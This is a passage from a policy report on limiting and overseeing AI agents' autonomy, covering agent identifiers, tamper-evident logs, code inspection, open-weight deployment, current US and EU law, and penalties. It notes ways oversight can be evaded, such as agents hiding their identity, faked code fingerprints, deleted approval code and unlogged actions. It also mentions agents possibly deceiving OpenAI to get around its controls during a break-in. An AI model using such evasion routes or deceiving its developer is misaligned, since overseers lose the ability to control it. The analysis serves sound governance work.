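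Some companies have reason to hide their agents because websites may block them. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Browser Use, another agent maker, advertises that its product browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots. Voluntary identifiers will therefore mostly cover agents from companies that are willing to cooperate.

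Identifiers also put privacy at risk. A clinic, a divorce lawyer and a shop could combine their records of a person whose agent used the same identifier with all of them. Using a different identifier for each website would prevent this, but then no website could add up what the agent had done elsewhere. An outside service could hold the list that connects the identifiers and open it only to investigators, though thieves and intrusive governments would want that list.

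### Logs that reveal tampering

A deployer that breaks a cap may be tempted to edit its log. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>)

Here e<sub>n</sub> is the nth entry, H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and h<sub>n</sub> is the fingerprint stored with the entry. If someone removes an $18,000 payment from entry 212, the fingerprints of that entry and all later ones no longer match. The manufacturer could recalculate them all, so it would also have to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, perhaps every hour. The outsider could later prove that the log had changed, without ever having read the log.

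An inspector who has only the log can't detect an action that the software never recorded. They would have to compare the log with someone else's records. If the bank's records show 47 payments and the log shows 46, the log is missing one. But when an agent reads a file on the company's own computer, there may be no other record to compare the log with.

Useful logs contain a lot of private information. The invoice agent's log would include suppliers' emails and bank details. To show that a clerk really supervised the agent, it might also record which invoices the clerk opened and for how long, which would let the manufacturer monitor the clerk's speed. Deleting logs early protects privacy, but it can destroy the evidence of losses that build up slowly, such as a bill the agent pays twice every month.

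### What an inspector can learn from the code

Logs record an agent's past actions, but a reviewer can also read its code to see some of what it could do. For *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions available, the environment it runs in, the limits on exchanges between agents, how often it consults a human, and what the user can observe.

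Eight of the ten applications let the agent run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user after starting. The researchers could find much of this in a few settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Even when it is set to "always", an application with an automatic reply may continue after a delay if nobody answers, so an inspector of the invoice agent would also have to check for such a reply.

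The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.65 for human input but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools. Code inspection therefore looks more useful for checking that an agent must ask for approval than for checking which kinds of action it can take.

Code contains less personal information than logs but more trade secrets. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, 23 are fully closed-source, so inspectors would need a legal right to read the code and would have to keep it confidential. They would also need proof that the deployer runs the version they inspected. The software could log a fingerprint of its own code each time it starts, but a dishonest deployer could fake the fingerprint unless the machine's hardware or the cloud platform verified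 it.

### Open-weight models on private machines

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. If the manufacturer ran one on its own computers, no model provider would receive the agent's requests, so none could count or refuse them. The manufacturer could also use open-source agent software and delete the code that requests approval.

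The bank could still refuse payments above $150,000 a day, and a supplier's website could reject an order. These limits work the same way whatever model the agent uses. If the agent runs on rented machines, the cloud platform could see how long the machines ran and what they connected to, but it would have to read its customers' data to learn much more.

If an agent did AI research or wrote malicious software on private machines, without touching another company's system, outsiders would have no record of it until someone used the result. The law could still bind the deployer, but a regulator would have to learn about the work from an inspection, an employee or perhaps a large purchase of processors.

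### Whether current law contains a cap

None of the six texts in the table limits an agent's autonomy in minutes, steps or dollars. Two of them single out kinds of decision or action for human approval.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Closest thing to an autonomy cap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human-oversight duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people must confirm certain biometric identifications |
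| California SB 53 | In force | A developer must follow its own published framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | None known, but independent audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Suggested list of actions that need approval |

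The EU's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and people must be able to override the system and stop it safely. Its one categorical rule is that a deployer using remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities may be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

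The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a recital, an explanatory passage of the Act, that comes closer to a general cap. The recital calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but only "where appropriate", and it leaves the constraints to the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, suspend its use if it presents certain risks, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

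These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Even once they apply, they would probably not cover the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not among the listed high-risk uses.

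*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. It requires each of these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A cap on agents' autonomy would become binding if a developer wrote it into its framework, but the developer could remove the cap by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

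New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The office probably could not use this authority to cap agents' autonomy, because the Act is mainly about disclosure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out the independent audits included in earlier drafts.

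The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

The draft federal SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on the growth of capabilities, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Those limits would apply to what models can do, so a company could still give existing models more autonomy. Most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law.

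Singapore's framework names the most kinds of action, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

### Agents used only inside a company

Many of these duties begin when a company releases a model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that uses a new model only for its own research does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Agents used inside a company to speed up AI research may therefore receive the least outside scrutiny.

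California and New York partly close this gap. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers must also explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

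Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that neither law defines "extensively". An agent that runs 300 experiments a week might qualify, or its developer might call the work ordinary testing. The state also receives only summaries, which it cannot independently verify. A model can change a lot between reports. A company might assess a system in January, then retrain it and connect new tools every day in February. If the company considers each change minor, it may not have to disclose any of them until the next summary.

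EU law may reach further, because it covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. Nobody has tested this argument. Even if they are right, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process, because a company doesn't have to submit detailed reports on a model until it places the model on the market.

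Courts might interpret "deploy" in some other laws to cover more than public or commercial release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that this reading was usually possible. But the definitions in SB 53 and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, leave little room for it. The federal bill would forbid companies to deploy a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only once someone outside the developer has access.

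That bill would also let officials request code and model weights, but if nobody outside the developer has seen a model, they might not know which company to ask. New York's law helps by making large developers register, although the register doesn't list their internal systems. Both the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's proposals include resident evaluators, who could see which agents a company runs and what access those agents have. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site.

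### Penalties, audits, incident reports and liability

A bank can enforce a spending limit without the deployer's cooperation by refusing a payment. Limits that depend on the deployer's cooperation need some consequence for violations.

Fines under the state laws are small for the companies they cover. BillTrack50 (2025) puts California's maximum at $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the governor announced $1 million and $3 million instead. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that breaches the oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

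The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If a regulator discovers one breach in 20, a $1 million fine costs the company an average of $50,000 per breach. A company could gain more than that by letting its agents exceed a cap for a week. Better records would make breaches easier to detect, which would raise the expected cost without a larger fine.

Audits can find a breach before it does harm. An auditor could try a forbidden login or plant a fake request to see whether the limit works. But an audit needs a standard, and where the law sets no limit, an auditor can at most check whether a developer keeps its own promises. A developer that promises little will pass easily. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

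Incident reports are written after a failure, and the state laws require them only for severe failures. New York will allow 72 hours to file a report, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, such as more than $1 billion in property losses. PocketOS's deleted database would not qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face might, but probably only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

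The reporting deadline also depends on when the company notices the incident. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If California's 15-day period had started only then, a report could have arrived as late as 24 days after the break-in. Reports are more useful for learning how often agents fail, since California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. Those totals would be more informative if the reporting threshold were lower, for example if it covered any agent action that exceeds a cap and affects another company.

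Liability gives the victim a reason to investigate, which helps where regulators have few staff. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. New York's RAISE Act, at least before the 2026 amendments that Mondaq describes, gave victims no right to sue under it. A supplier harmed by the invoice agent would struggle to prove what happened if the manufacturer held the only log. A court could be allowed to presume that the agent broke its cap whenever the deployer's log is missing or altered, so a deployer that kept poor records would lose its defence.
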